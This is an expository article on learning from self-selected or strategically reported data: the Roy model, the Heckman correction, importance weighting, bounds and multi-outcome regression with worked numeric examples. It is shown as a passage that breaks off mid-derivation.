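# Learning from strategically reported or selectively observed data in machine learning

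## How selection and self-interest get into training data

Most machine learning methods assume that the training examples are independent draws from the population on which the model will be used. Real records often break this assumption because someone's choice affects what gets recorded. A hospital file shows the result of only the treatment the doctor chose, and a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. Economists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in relation to wages. Machine learning researchers have since also studied people who react to the model itself, for instance by hiding a bad test score from it.

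A *selection rule*, which may be known or unknown, determines which part of the full data is recorded. *Self-selection* occurs when the people or processes that generate the data select what is recorded based on the outcomes.

### Roy's village

The standard example comes from A. D. Roy, an economist who asked in 1951 how people sort themselves between occupations. A village has two trades, fishing and hunting rabbits. In *The Roy Model* (Taber, 2015), fish and rabbits each have a price, villagers know in advance what they would catch, and everyone takes the trade that pays them more. An analyst records each person's trade and income and wants to know what the average villager could earn by fishing.

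Suppose that a villager's fishing income F and hunting income H are independent and normally distributed, each measured in standard deviations from the village average. A villager fishes when F is larger than H. The difference F − H has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. A normal variable with mean 0 averages 0.80 standard deviations when it is positive, so the difference averages 1.41 × 0.80, or 1.13, among fishers. F contributes half of that on average, so the average recorded fishing income is about 0.56, while the average over the whole village is 0. An analyst who estimates the village average from the recorded incomes is off by more than half a standard deviation. Recording more villagers' incomes in the same way would not correct this error.

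The hunters' fishing incomes, which nobody records, average −0.56. A fisher who had to hunt would lose 1.13 on average, but recorded income averages 0.56 in both trades, so comparing them suggests that the choice of trade makes no difference. *Roy Model Simple Case*, a set of lecture notes from Duke University, says that Roy's article corrected this mistake among economists, who had treated the difference in mean earnings between two occupations as the gain or loss from switching. Recorded income also understates the spread, with a variance of 0.68 compared with 1 for either trade in the whole population. This agrees with a more general result in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) that, if the logarithms of skills follow a normal distribution, earnings are less unequal when people choose their occupations freely than when they are assigned at random.

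The bias need not be upward. For normally distributed incomes, Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, derives a formula that gives the average recorded fishing income as

μ + λ (σ_F² − σ_FH) / σ*

Here μ is the population average, σ_F² is the variance of fishing income, σ_FH is its covariance with hunting income, and σ* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two incomes. The factor λ is positive, grows as fewer people choose to fish, and equals 0.80 when half of them do. The sign of the bias therefore depends on whether the variance exceeds the covariance.

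Heckman (2021), in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model*, uses an example with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of either 0.5 or 1.9. If hunting has the larger variance and the two averages are equal, the formula puts fishers 0.20 above the village average for fishing with the low covariance and 0.66 below it with the high one. The high covariance implies a correlation of 0.95, so nearly every gifted fisher is an even more gifted hunter and goes hunting. Autor shows that fishers and hunters cannot both fall below the village average for their own trade, because that would require a correlation above 1. An analyst who knows only that people chose for themselves still does not know the direction of the error, because it depends on the covariance between the two incomes, and no villager earns both.

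### The general form, and some terms

Write y for an outcome and x for the recorded features of a case. The learner (the analyst or algorithm that fits the model) wants E[y | x], the average outcome among all cases with features x. A standard regression on the recorded cases estimates E[y | x, observed]. If y equals f(x) plus an error ε that averages zero at every x, then

E[y | x, observed] = f(x) + E[ε | x, observed]

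and the last term is the selection bias. It usually changes with x, so it tilts the fitted relationship as well as shifting it. Let fishing income rise by one for each unit of x, say height, and leave hunting income as before. At x = 0 the recorded fishing average is 0.56. At x = 2 it is 2.11, since 92 per cent of such tall people fish and selection hardly touches them. The analyst sees a gain of 0.77 per unit of height where the true gain is 1.

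*Potential outcomes* are the results that each available option would have given. The record usually holds only one of them, as when a villager could earn an income from fishing or from hunting but does only one. Under *selection on observables*, selection is unrelated to the outcome once the learner holds the recorded variables fixed, so the bias term is zero at every x. An example is a survey that samples city dwellers at twice the rate of country people, picks at random within each group, and records where each person lives. Under *selection on unobservables*, selection is still related to the outcome after the recorded variables are held fixed, as when a villager goes fishing because of a talent with nets that the analyst never measured. Without further assumptions, the recorded data cannot show which kind the learner faces, because the outcomes needed to tell them apart are missing.

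An *instrument* is a variable that affects selection but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. The number of rabbits near a villager's home could be an instrument, because it changes who goes fishing but not how much each person would catch. Where rabbits are so scarce that hunting income averages −2, 92 per cent of villagers fish, and the recorded fishing average drops from 0.56 to 0.11, close to the true average of 0.

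A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value or, in Taber's wording, if no other value is consistent with the joint distribution of the data. The share of villagers who fish is identified. If the analyst assumes only that people take the better-paying trade, the average income that all villagers would earn from fishing is not identified, because a hunter's fishing income could be any number below that hunter's recorded income.

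Most of this vocabulary comes from labour economics. Statisticians such as Karl Pearson had worked on truncated samples early in the twentieth century, and Roy's article added the idea that people truncate the sample themselves. In 1974 Gronau, Lewis and Heckman each studied self-selection in data on wages and labour supply, which record wages only for people who work. Heckman then devised a two-equation method, the Heckman correction, which became a standard tool. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, recounts this work. Machine learning researchers took up the subject later. In 2010 Dekel and colleagues studied agents who misreport labels, and in 2016 Hardt and colleagues introduced "strategic classification", in which people change their features to suit a classifier.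 *What Makes A Good Fisherman* (2022), by Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues, gave the first efficient algorithms for Roy's problem with linear models. *Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time* (2026) continues that work.

### Five situations

These separate literatures share examples and often terms, so it is easy to apply a remedy from one to another where it fails. The table classifies five situations by who selects, whether that party reacts to the model, and whether the distortion enters in training or at deployment, when the finished model makes decisions.

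| Situation | Example | Who selects | Reaction to the model | Where the distortion enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing case | No wage on record for people without a job | The person, an official or a survey rule | None, unless the model makes the selecting decision | Training |
| One outcome out of several | Income from the chosen trade only | A worker, an expert or a market | None | Training |
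| Withheld data | An applicant sends one of two scores | The person whom the decision concerns | Yes, to the decision rule or a guess at it | Deployment, then any training on the files collected |
| Altered features | A borrower opens extra credit accounts before applying | The person whom the decision concerns | Yes, to the decision rule | Deployment, then any retraining |
| Misreport aimed at the model | A reviewer exaggerates a rating to move the average | The person who supplies the data | Yes, to the learning method, before the model exists | Training |

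*Analyzing Data with Systematic Bias* (Zampetakis, 2022) follows the usual terminology, in which data are censored when the learner knows a case exists but can't see its value, and truncated when the case is missing altogether. Selection can occur without anyone's motive, as when a telescope truncates its data by registering only stars above some brightness. It can also result from a motive unrelated to any model, as when a job-seeker turns down every offer below some wage.

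A lender has the applications of everyone it turned down but never learns whether they would have repaid. Repayment is what machine-learning researchers call a *selective label*, an outcome that exists only for cases in which a decision maker acted in a certain way. If the lender uses a model to decide, each version's decisions determine which outcomes are available to train the next, even if no applicant acts strategically. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) treats selective labels as a special case of selection bias and studies them in populations that react to the model.

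In Roy's village, the record shows what each villager earned from the work they chose, but not what they would have earned from the other. The known income still puts an upper limit on the missing one, since a fisher who earns 0.3 would have earned at most 0.3 by hunting. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe a doctor's treatment choices in the same way, assuming that the doctor picks whatever will work best for the patient and may see things that are not in the file. Their housing example, which goes back to Fair and Jaffee in 1972, is harder because the number of houses sold is the smaller of supply and demand, and the sales figures do not show which. The housing market is therefore an *unknown-index* problem, whereas the village is a *known-index* problem because the data show which model (fishing or hunting) produced each income.

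An applicant who can only withhold data can leave out a poor score but cannot turn it into a good one. Being able to alter features gives a person more options. In the usual set-up, described by Podimata (2025) in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, the decision maker announces a rule, and each agent then chooses the features that bring the most value under that rule, minus the cost of the change. The new features may be real. The borrower in the table does hold the extra credit accounts, but their connection with repayment has changed because people now open accounts to satisfy the rule. Some changes do affect the outcome. For example, a student who studies harder to pass an admission threshold becomes a better student. Podimata distinguishes this improvement from gaming, which leaves the outcome unchanged. A decision maker who suppresses both loses the benefit of the improvement.

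In each of those cases the agent takes the rule as given and tries to get a better result from it, but an agent may also misreport to change the rule itself. Suppose a site scores a restaurant by its average rating, four people have given it 4 stars, and a fifth thinks it deserves 3. An honest 3 brings the average to 3.8, while a rating of 1 brings it to 3.4, which is closer to what the fifth reviewer believes. Podimata distinguishes such misreported labels from altered features, and the two call for different remedies. When people alter features, the decision maker has to anticipate how they will respond to a finished rule, whereas the incentive to misreport labels comes from how the rule is computed from the reports.

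### Noise, mixtures and poisoning

Random noise in the outcomes is the mildest of the related problems. If the analyst misreads each income by an amount that averages zero and is unrelated to the income, the errors average out as the sample grows, whereas selection bias remains however large the sample is, as the village example showed.

In a mixture model, each record also comes from one of several hidden processes, but chance picks the process. If every villager chose a trade by tossing a coin, the data would still hold one income per person, and the average recorded fishing income would be 0, the correct value. The main contrast Cherapanamjeri and colleagues draw is that the choice of component is exogenous (it does not depend on the results) in a mixture but endogenous (the results determine it) under self-selection. When the data show which component produced each record, a learner can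 easily handle a mixture by fitting each group separately. In Roy's village, the same procedure gives an average fishing income of 0.56 instead of 0.

Data poisoning means that an attacker plants or rewrites training examples to damage a model. The closest framework in statistical theory is adversarial corruption, and Zampetakis compares the two. In the corruption model, an adversary may change a small share of the records in any way, and the rest are sound. That share limits the accuracy. With 1 per cent of records corrupted, an estimate of the distribution function is guaranteed only to within about one percentage point, however much data is collected. Selection distorts the whole data set, so a guarantee that depends on most records being sound does not apply. However, the learner knows something about the distortion, because the same rule acted on every record and belongs to a family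 that the learner can describe. Zampetakis reports that in an auction where the record holds only the highest bid and its bidder, an algorithm can recover each bidder's distribution of bids to any accuracy, provided that the bids are independent of one another.

The reviewer who gave 1 star may affect the data in the same way as someone poisoning it, but the two have different aims. The reviewer has an honest opinion and might well report it if the site combined ratings differently. An attacker who wants to break the model has no honest report to give, so the learner can only limit the damage.

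### A hard case: two tests, one score

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues consider an applicant who takes tests A and B and may send a college either score. They assume the applicant works out the chance of acceptance with each score and sends the one with the higher chance. Both scores are genuine, so this is not misreporting, and the college does receive the applicant's file. That leaves two rows of the table, one outcome out of several and withheld data, and the case fits both. They introduce the problem as strategic reporting, then solve it as known-index self-selection with an unusually complicated selection rule.

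Suppose a college asks each applicant to send one of two test scores and treats the tests alike. Applicants then send the higher score. If scores on the two tests are independent standard normal draws, the scores on file average 0.56 for each test, against a true average of 0. How the college should handle this bias depends on what it does next. If it only wants to learn from last year's files how scores relate to schooling, it can take last year's selection rule as fixed and correct for it.

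Now suppose the college decides that test B is harder and adds one point to every B score. Applicants then send A only when it beats B by more than a point, which happens about 24 per cent of the time. The average A score on file rises to 0.92, and the average B score, before the bonus, falls to 0.29, although no student has become better or worse at either test. A correction based on last year's rule would be wrong for both tests because the college changed its policy. From then on, applicants are withholding data in response to a rule. An applicant who retakes test A without further study, hoping for better luck, goes beyond withholding data and alters a feature.

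## Correcting for who enters the sample

If a survey reaches city dwellers at twice the rate of country people, the analyst can easily correct it by counting every country person twice. Importance weighting applies this idea to any selection that depends only on recorded variables. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) describes it as the common correction for biased samples in machine learning. Weighting fails when unrecorded causes of the outcome also affect selection. The analyst must then model the selection itself, for example with Heckman's model, or report a range instead of a single number.

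### Importance weighting

Suppose the survey covers a district of 500 city dwellers, who earn 30,000 a year on average, and 500 country people, who earn 20,000, so the district's average is 25,000. The survey reaches 40 per cent of the city dwellers and 20 per cent of the country people, chosen at random within each group. It therefore records 200 city incomes and 100 country incomes, which average about 26,700. Importance weighting counts each recorded person as one divided by their chance of selection, which is 2.5 people for a city dweller and 5 for a country person. The weighted sample then represents 500 people from each group, and its average is 25,000.

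In general, let S = 1 mark a recorded case and let π(x) be the chance that a case with features x gets recorded. If such cases have frequency p(x) in the population, they have frequency p(x)π(x)/P(S = 1) among the recorded cases. Multiplying by the weight

w(x) = P(S = 1) / π(x)

restores p(x). To train a model, the learner multiplies the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) on each recorded case by w(x) and minimises the total. The weighted loss then has the right average:

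E[w(x) · loss | S = 1] = E[loss]

A learner with no list of the unrecorded cases may still have a separate sample of features from the population of interest. By Bayes' rule, w(x) equals the density of x in that population divided by its density in the training data. In 2000, Shimodaira proposed weighting by this ratio.

The equation holds only under selection on observables. Machine learning researchers call this assumption covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs differs between training and use while the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same. Statisticians who work on incomplete data call it "missing at random", and *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) treats data missing at random as a covariate shift problem.

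Every kind of case must also have some chance of entering the record. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (Dolgikh and Potanin, 2026) gives the example of a study of health and wages among people aged 16 to 54 in a country that bans employment under 18. Reweighting the adult workers cannot make them represent the 16-year-olds, who have no chance of being selected.

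Finally, the weights must be correct, or become correct as data accumulate. They are exact when the learner selects the examples itself. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) examines a form of active learning where this happens, in which an algorithm randomly chooses which examples to have labelled, using probabilities it has set. In other cases the analyst estimates the weights, and Cortes and colleagues analyse how errors in those estimates affect the trained model.

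Under selection on observables, the recorded cases have the same average outcome as the population at every x. A model flexible enough to fit E[y | x] therefore needs no weights, given enough data. Weights matter when estimating an overall average, as in the survey, or when the model is too simple to fit E[y | x]. For example, a straight line cannot match a curve everywhere, and weighting moves its errors away from the inputs that are common in the population.

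Weighting also makes estimates noisier. If 99 recorded cases have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, that single case carries half the total weight, and the average is about as precise as one from four equally weighted cases. One remedy, also proposed by Shimodaira, is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns the weight of 100 into 10 and cuts that case's share to 9 per cent, but it corrects only part of the bias. Analysts usually pick a single power by a statistical criterion or by cross-validation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single power ignores the uncertainty about how much weighting is right.

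Another refinement protects against wrong weights. The analyst predicts an income m(x) for everyone in the district, recorded or not, adds up the predictions, adds (y − m(x))/π(x) for each recorded person, and divides the total by the 1,000 inhabitants. Suppose the model predicts 30,000 for city dwellers, which is right, and 22,000 for country people, which is 2,000 too high. The predictions average 26,000. The 100 recorded country people earn on average 2,000 less than predicted, and each counts five times, which lowers the estimate by 1,000 to the correct 25,000. If instead the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right if either the predictions or the weights are right.

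Bia, Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Double machine learning for sample selection models*, build estimates of this kind for the effect of a treatment. They fit the predictions and the selection chances with flexible learners on one part of the data and compute the estimate on another, so that small errors in the fitted models have little effect on it. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, learn the weights directly with a random forest, which avoids dividing by very small estimated chances. They simulated data in which selection on observables held and the true effect was 1. With 16,000 cases, their estimates averaged 1.03 and those from Bia and colleagues' method averaged 1.06, so some bias remained even though the sample was large and the assumption held.

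### When selection depends on the outcome

Suppose that in the same district, half the country people earn 10,000 and respond at a rate of 10 per cent, while the other half earn 30,000 and respond at a rate of 30 per cent. The overall response rate among country people is still 20 per cent, so the weight of 5 is still correct. But the survey now records 25 poorer country people and 75 better-off ones, whose incomes average 25,000 instead of 20,000. The weighted average for the district is then 27,500.

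Weighting has restored the equal mix of city and country people. But each recorded country person now counts as five people with the same income, while most of the people missing from the record were poorer. In the notation of the previous section, weights change how much each x counts but not E[y | x, observed], so the bias term E[ε | x, observed] remains.

Weights based on the outcome would work. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives them as

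w(x, y) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, y)

on condition that every combination of features and outcome has some chance of selection. In the district, each poor country person would count as 10 people and each better-off one as 3.33. The weighted record would then hold 250 of each, with the correct average of 20,000.

The response rates of 10 and 30 per cent are hard to learn. To calculate the rate among the poor, an analyst has to know how many poor people did not respond, but the survey has no incomes for people who did not respond. An outside source can sometimes supply the figure, such as tax records that give the number of low earners in each area. In other cases the researcher set the rates in advance, as in a medical study that enrols every patient with a rare disease and one in a hundred healthy people. Otherwise, the analyst needs assumptions about how selection and outcome are related.

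### The Heckman correction

Heckman's method makes that connection explicit with one equation for selection and one for the outcome:

- selection: a case enters the record if w·γ + u > 0
- outcome: y = x·β + ε

Here x holds the features that affect the outcome. The vector w, which no longer denotes a weight, holds the features that affect selection, usually x and at least one instrument. The coefficients γ and β are unknown. The terms u and ε stand for unrecorded causes, and the method assumes that they follow a bivariate normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of u is set to 1 without loss of generality, because selection depends only on the sign of w·γ + u. The standard deviation of ε is σ, and the correlation between u and ε is ρ. If ρ is zero, selection is on observables.

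The bias follows in a few steps. When two variables are jointly normal, one equals a multiple of the other plus an independent remainder, so

ε = ρσu + v

with v independent of u. Write a for w·γ. A case enters the record when u > −a, which happens with probability Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Selection does not disturb v, which still averages zero among the recorded cases. A standard normal variable that exceeds −a averages φ(a)/Φ(a), where φ is the normal density. This quantity is the inverse Mills ratio, λ(a). Hence

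E[y | x, w, observed] = x·β + ρσλ(a)

and the last term is the selection bias. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1 it takes these values:

| Chance of selection | Inverse Mills ratio | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 |

In Roy's village, the correlation between fishing income and the advantage of fishing over hunting is 0.71 and half the villagers fish, so the same formula gives 0.71 × 0.80, or about 0.56, as found earlier. The recorded outcomes are too high when ρ is positive and too low when it is negative.

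The formula also explains why the number of young children a woman has would help predict wages among women who work, even if it has no effect on what any woman could earn. Young children affect whether a woman takes a job, so their number is related to wages in the sample through λ. Heckman therefore suggested that when such variables appear to explain wages in a regression, this may be evidence of selection bias.

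The two-step version of the correction treats λ as a missing variable:

1. Fit a probit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal curve) of selection on w, using all cases, recorded or not. This gives an estimate of γ.
2. Compute λ for each recorded case, and regress y on x and λ among the recorded cases. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

The analyst then drops the λ term and predicts with x·β. The first step requires the features of unrecorded cases, so the method works for censored data but not truncated data. The usual standard errors are wrong because λ is an estimate. The implied correlation can also fall outside the range from −1 to 1. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, obtained a correlation of 1.15 from simulated data in which the true value was exactly 1.

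The joint version chooses all the parameters at once to maximise the log-likelihood. An unrecorded case contributes log Φ(−a). A recorded case with standardised error e = (y − x·β)/σ contributes

log[φ(e)/σ] + log Φ( (a + ρe) / √(1 − ρ²) )

The first part measures how well the outcome equation fits, and the second is the log of the chance that a case with this outcome enters the record. The joint version uses the data more efficiently, but its likelihood can have several peaks. Toomet and Henningsen re-estimated a textbook wage equation for married women from a poor starting point, and the search stalled with ρ at 0.9999997. A more robust search found a higher peak than the published one. They also report that in 1976 Heckman estimated that the two-step version cost $15 to compute and the joint version $700, and recommended the two-step version for exploratory work.

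Both versions assume a continuous outcome. *Selection Bias in Linear Regression, Logit and Probit Models* (Dubin and Rivers, 1989) extends the approach to yes-or-no outcomes, provides a test for selection bias, and applies the method to candidate preference in the 1984 US presidential election.

### Instruments and the normal curve

An instrument lets the analyst measure selection bias by comparing cases that differ only in their chance of selection. Suppose two groups have the same x, but the instrument gives one a 50 per cent chance of selection and the other 90 per cent. Their recorded outcomes average 2.40 and 2.10. The instrument has no effect on the outcome, so the gap of 0.30 must come from selection. The groups' inverse Mills ratios are 0.80 and 0.20, so ρσ is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.80 from 2.40, or 0.5 × 0.20 from 2.10, gives a population average of 2.00.

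Without an instrument, a depends on x alone, and there are no two groups to compare. The analyst can separate ρσλ(a) from x·β only because λ is curved and x·β is linear. But λ is nearly straight over much of its range. As the chance of selection rises from 50 to 84 per cent, λ falls from 0.80 to 0.29, staying within about 0.03 of a straight line. With ρσ = 0.5, the correction therefore depends entirely on a bend of less than 0.02 in the average outcome, while individual outcomes vary by more than fifty times as much. If the true relationship between x and y bends slightly, or the errors are not quite normal, the analyst will mistake that for selection.

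Toomet and Henningsen show how much precision is lost when the same variable drives both selection and outcome. They simulated 500 cases with a true intercept of 0, a true slope of 1 and a true correlation of −0.7. When separate variables drove selection and outcome, joint estimation gave an intercept of 0.00 (SE 0.13) and a correlation of −0.54 (SE 0.15). When one variable drove both, it gave an intercept of −0.55 (SE 0.56) and a correlation of −0.13 (SE 0.73). That correlation estimate is compatible with almost any value.

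The errors in those data were exactly normal, as the method assumes. Another simulation with no instrument used skewed errors and a version of the model with two possible outcomes. The search for a maximum usually failed to converge. In a run where it did converge, it estimated one intercept as −0.55, with a standard error of only 0.06, though the true value was 0. The small standard error would have given a user no reason to doubt the estimate.

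Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, recommends checking how collinear λ is with the other regressors before choosing a method. If collinearity is low, the joint version is preferable, and the two-step version gives reasonable results. If it is high, Puhani finds ordinary regression on the recorded cases the most robust of the simple estimators. That regression leaves the selection bias in place but avoids a correction that could be very imprecise.

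The correction can do without an instrument in one situation, when selection hardly affects some group of cases. When Toomet and Henningsen widened the range of the single variable from between 0 and 1 to between −5 and 5, the standard error of the correlation fell to 0.09. Nearly every case at the top of that range enters the record, so an ordinary regression there is almost free of bias whatever the shape of the error distribution. Econometricians call this identification at infinity. It assumes that the relationship found in that group also holds for the other cases.

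Good instruments are scarce. Toomet and Henningsen remark that the two requirements tend to conflict, since a variable that strongly affects whether people enter the record often affects their outcomes too. One cannot tell from the recorded data whether it does, because a direct effect on the outcome looks the same as a selection effect. For surveys, Dolgikh and Potanin point to the interviewer's age, education and gender, which may affect whether a household reveals its food spending but plausibly not how much it spends. For machine learning, Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, suggests the sensor, site, annotator or batch that a record came from, or randomness deliberately added to data collection. An organisation that controls its own data collection can add such randomness, which is more dependable than looking for an instrument afterwards.

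### Relaxing the assumptions

To answer the objection about the normal curve, some econometricians replace the bivariate normal distribution with a more flexible family. Semiparametric versions go further and replace ρσλ(a) with an unknown smooth function of the chance of selection, and estimate it from the data. These versions need an instrument, because without an assumed shape, nothing else separates the unknown function from the effect of x. Adding a constant to the unknown function and subtracting it from the outcome equation also leaves the fit unchanged, so the overall level of the outcome is identified only if some cases have a chance of selection close to 1.

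Double machine learning relaxes assumptions about the shape of the other equations. For selection on unobservables, Bia and colleagues use flexible learners to estimate the chance of selection from the treatment, the features and an instrument. The analyst then compares treated and untreated cases with the same features and the same chance of selection, so that the unrecorded causes of selection have the same distribution in both groups. This identifies the effect of the treatment among recorded cases only. People outside the record differ in their unrecorded traits, and if those traits alter how well the treatment works, the analyst cannot learn its effect on everyone from the recorded cases. To extend the result, Bia and colleagues must assume that the average effect is the same for recorded and unrecorded cases that share the same features and the same unrecorded cause of selection. They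 applied their methods to women in a study of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, where wages exist only for those with jobs, and found some evidence of positive longer-run effects.

Selection can also happen in stages. A survey contains a wage only if the person has a job and is willing to report the pay, and each condition may depend on different unrecorded causes. Dolgikh and Potanin extend double machine learning to handle several selection equations. Their simulations show that merging the conditions into one, or ignoring selection, can distort the estimated effect.

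These methods work well when Heckman's equations are too rigid, but they don't solve the problem of missing instruments. A neural network can fit E[y | x, observed] as closely as one likes without recovering E[y | x], the quantity we want.

### Weighting and the Heckman correction in a simulation

Howe's simulation, published in July 2026, compares the two corrections in deep learning. The input x is uniform between −3 and 3, and the outcome is sin(1.5x) + 0.5x plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that a case is recorded falls from about 95 per cent at x = −3 to 5 per cent at x = 3, and half of the 2,000 cases are recorded. An instrument also affects selection. The correlation ρ between the noise and the unrecorded cause of selection varies from 0 to 0.9.

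Each method fits five neural networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. The intervals around this average reflect how much the networks' predictions differ and the estimated noise, and should contain 90 per cent of new outcomes. The results below are for ρ = 0.9, averaged over eight runs, in the region where at most 30 per cent of cases enter the record. The Heckman figures are for the two-step version.

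| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Bias of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting with exact selection chances | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman correction with an instrument | 88.9% | 0.002 |

All the networks in the plain ensemble learn the same shifted average, so they agree with one another, and comparing their predictions does not reveal the shift. The plain ensemble does not have this problem when ρ is 0, so a shortage of data alone cannot be the cause.

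Howe explains that exact weights do worse than no weights because weighting concentrates training on the cases where selection has distorted the noise most. Cases selected despite a low chance usually have an unusual reason for being in the record, and weighting increases their influence. For example, suppose the instrument gives half the cases with the same x a 90 per cent chance of selection and the other half a 10 per cent chance. Without weights, the high-chance cases outnumber the others nine to one in the sample, and the biases in the earlier table average 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 0.18. Exact weights give both groups equal influence, which raises the average bias to 0.49.

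Without the instrument, the Heckman correction also fails. The bias of the two-step version rises from 0.002 to 0.778, and that of the joint version is 0.582. The joint version's estimated correlation averages 0.14, when the true value is 0.9. Its intervals still cover 84.7 per cent of outcomes, but only because the predictions of its five networks differ so much that the intervals become very wide. The two-step version covers 40.3 per cent.

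Howe generated the data with normal errors, as the correction assumes, so 88.9 per cent is what the method achieves when its assumptions hold. A harder test used real data on California house prices and wine quality, from which Howe removed half the cases by a rule that included an instrument. No method reached 90 per cent coverage in the under-sampled regions. The two-step correction had the smallest calibration error there, at 0.051 for houses and 0.138 for wine, compared with 0.201 and 0.223 for the plain ensemble and 0.235 and 0.252 for exact weighting. These results are stronger evidence for the correction than the generated data, though Howe still supplied the instrument.

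Howe used published benchmark scores as a case with no instrument. Papers with Code, a website that closed in 2025, collected the results that papers reported for their models, and most papers report on only some of the standard datasets. Howe fitted the joint version to these tables, with the score as the outcome and the decision to report it as the selection. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1. It is much more likely that the tables contain too little information to estimate the correlation than that the unrecorded causes of reporting and of the score are the same. The other fits disagree on the correlation's sign, with estimates of 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe proposes page limits at publication venues and the release dates of datasets as possible instruments.

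### Reporting a range

An analyst with no instrument can treat ρ as unknown and try several values, as Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021) suggest. If half the cases are recorded, σ is 1 and the recorded average is 2.40, then ρ values of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give population averages of 2.40, 2.20, 2.00 and 1.80. This range shows how strong selection would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst still assumes a normal distribution but no longer uses it to estimate ρ.

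Bjelac and colleagues also drop the assumption of a normal distribution. They show that the bias in an estimated treatment effect cannot exceed the product of three numbers. One comes from the data, and the other two measure how much an unrecorded cause contributes to the outcome and to selection. They applied this bound to the pay gap between men and women in the 2016 American Community Survey, in which some employed people do not report their wages. Among college graduates, the estimated gap was about 10 per cent without correcting for non-reporting and about 13 per cent with their correction. To reduce the gap to zero, an unrecorded cause would have to explain at least 6.3 per cent of the remaining variation in both wages and selection, which is more than any recorded variable explains.

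That comparison is reassuring only if the survey has not missed something more important than everything it measured. The estimate also depends on the method. Under the same assumption of selection on observables, the estimator of Bia and colleagues gives a gap of about 15 per cent, so the two corrected estimates are nearly as far from each other as the smaller one is from the uncorrected figure.

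The economist Charles Manski, in work that began in 1989, proposed assuming nothing about selection and reporting every population average consistent with the data. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the 70 per cent that are recorded average 0.6. The population average would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 if every missing outcome were 0, and 0.42 + 0.3 = 0.72 if every missing outcome were 1. It must lie between these worst-case bounds, whatever the selection rule. The range is as wide as the missing share, 0.30, so more data with the same share missing will not narrow it.

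An analyst can add assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. If the missing outcomes are no better on average than the recorded ones, the range shrinks to between 0.42 and 0.60. If they are the same on average, it shrinks to the single value 0.60, which is what the analyst would get by ignoring selection. An instrument narrows the range without any assumption about the distribution of the errors. Suppose that in a group with another value of the instrument, 90 per cent of outcomes are recorded and their average is 0.55. The bounds for that group are 0.495 and 0.595, and because the instrument does not affect the outcome, they apply to the first group too.

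The bounds on an average depend on the outcome having a lowest and a highest possible value. Wages have no upper limit, so if 30 per cent of them are missing, the average wage could be any amount above some minimum. The median can still be bounded, because even if every missing wage were very low or every one very high, the population median would lie between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the recorded wages.

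## Learning several models when only the chosen outcome is recorded

The Heckman correction handles a single outcome that is either recorded or missing. In Roy's village, everyone's income is recorded, but only from the one of two trades they chose, and the analyst wants to model income in both. The analyst also knows that each recorded income is the larger of the two that the person could have earned. This knowledge can replace an instrument, but only under strong assumptions about the noise.

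In the version that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study, each case has features x and k possible outcomes

y_j = w_j·x + ε_j, for j = 1, …, k

The noise terms ε_j are normal, independent of x and of one another, and have a known standard deviation, which is 1 in the examples below. A selection rule picks one of the k outcomes. The learner sees x and the chosen outcome, along with its index j in the known-index problem but not in the unknown-index problem. In both problems the learner knows the selection rule and has to estimate all k coefficient vectors w_j.

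### How the bias affects both models

In a simple case with one feature x, the two outcomes are y1 = x + noise and y2 = noise, and only the larger one is recorded. In the village example, x is height, which raises fishing income (y1) but not hunting income (y2).

| x | Chance that y1 wins | Average y1 when it wins (truth) | Average y2 when it wins (truth) | Average of all recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
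| −2 | 8% | −0.68 (−2) | 0.11 (0) | 0.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 (0) | 0.56 (0) | 0.56 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.11 (2) | 1.32 (0) | 2.05 |

For y1, a line through the averages at x = 0 and x = 2 has the slope of 0.77 found earlier, instead of 1. The error for y2 is arguably worse, because the same procedure gives a slope of 0.38 even though height has no effect on y2. Tall people hunt only if they are unusually good at it, so tall hunters earn more on average than other hunters, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that height helps in hunting.

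### Estimation with a known index

A record in which y1 won with the value y contributes two terms to the log-likelihood:

log φ(y − w1·x) + log Φ(y − w2·x)

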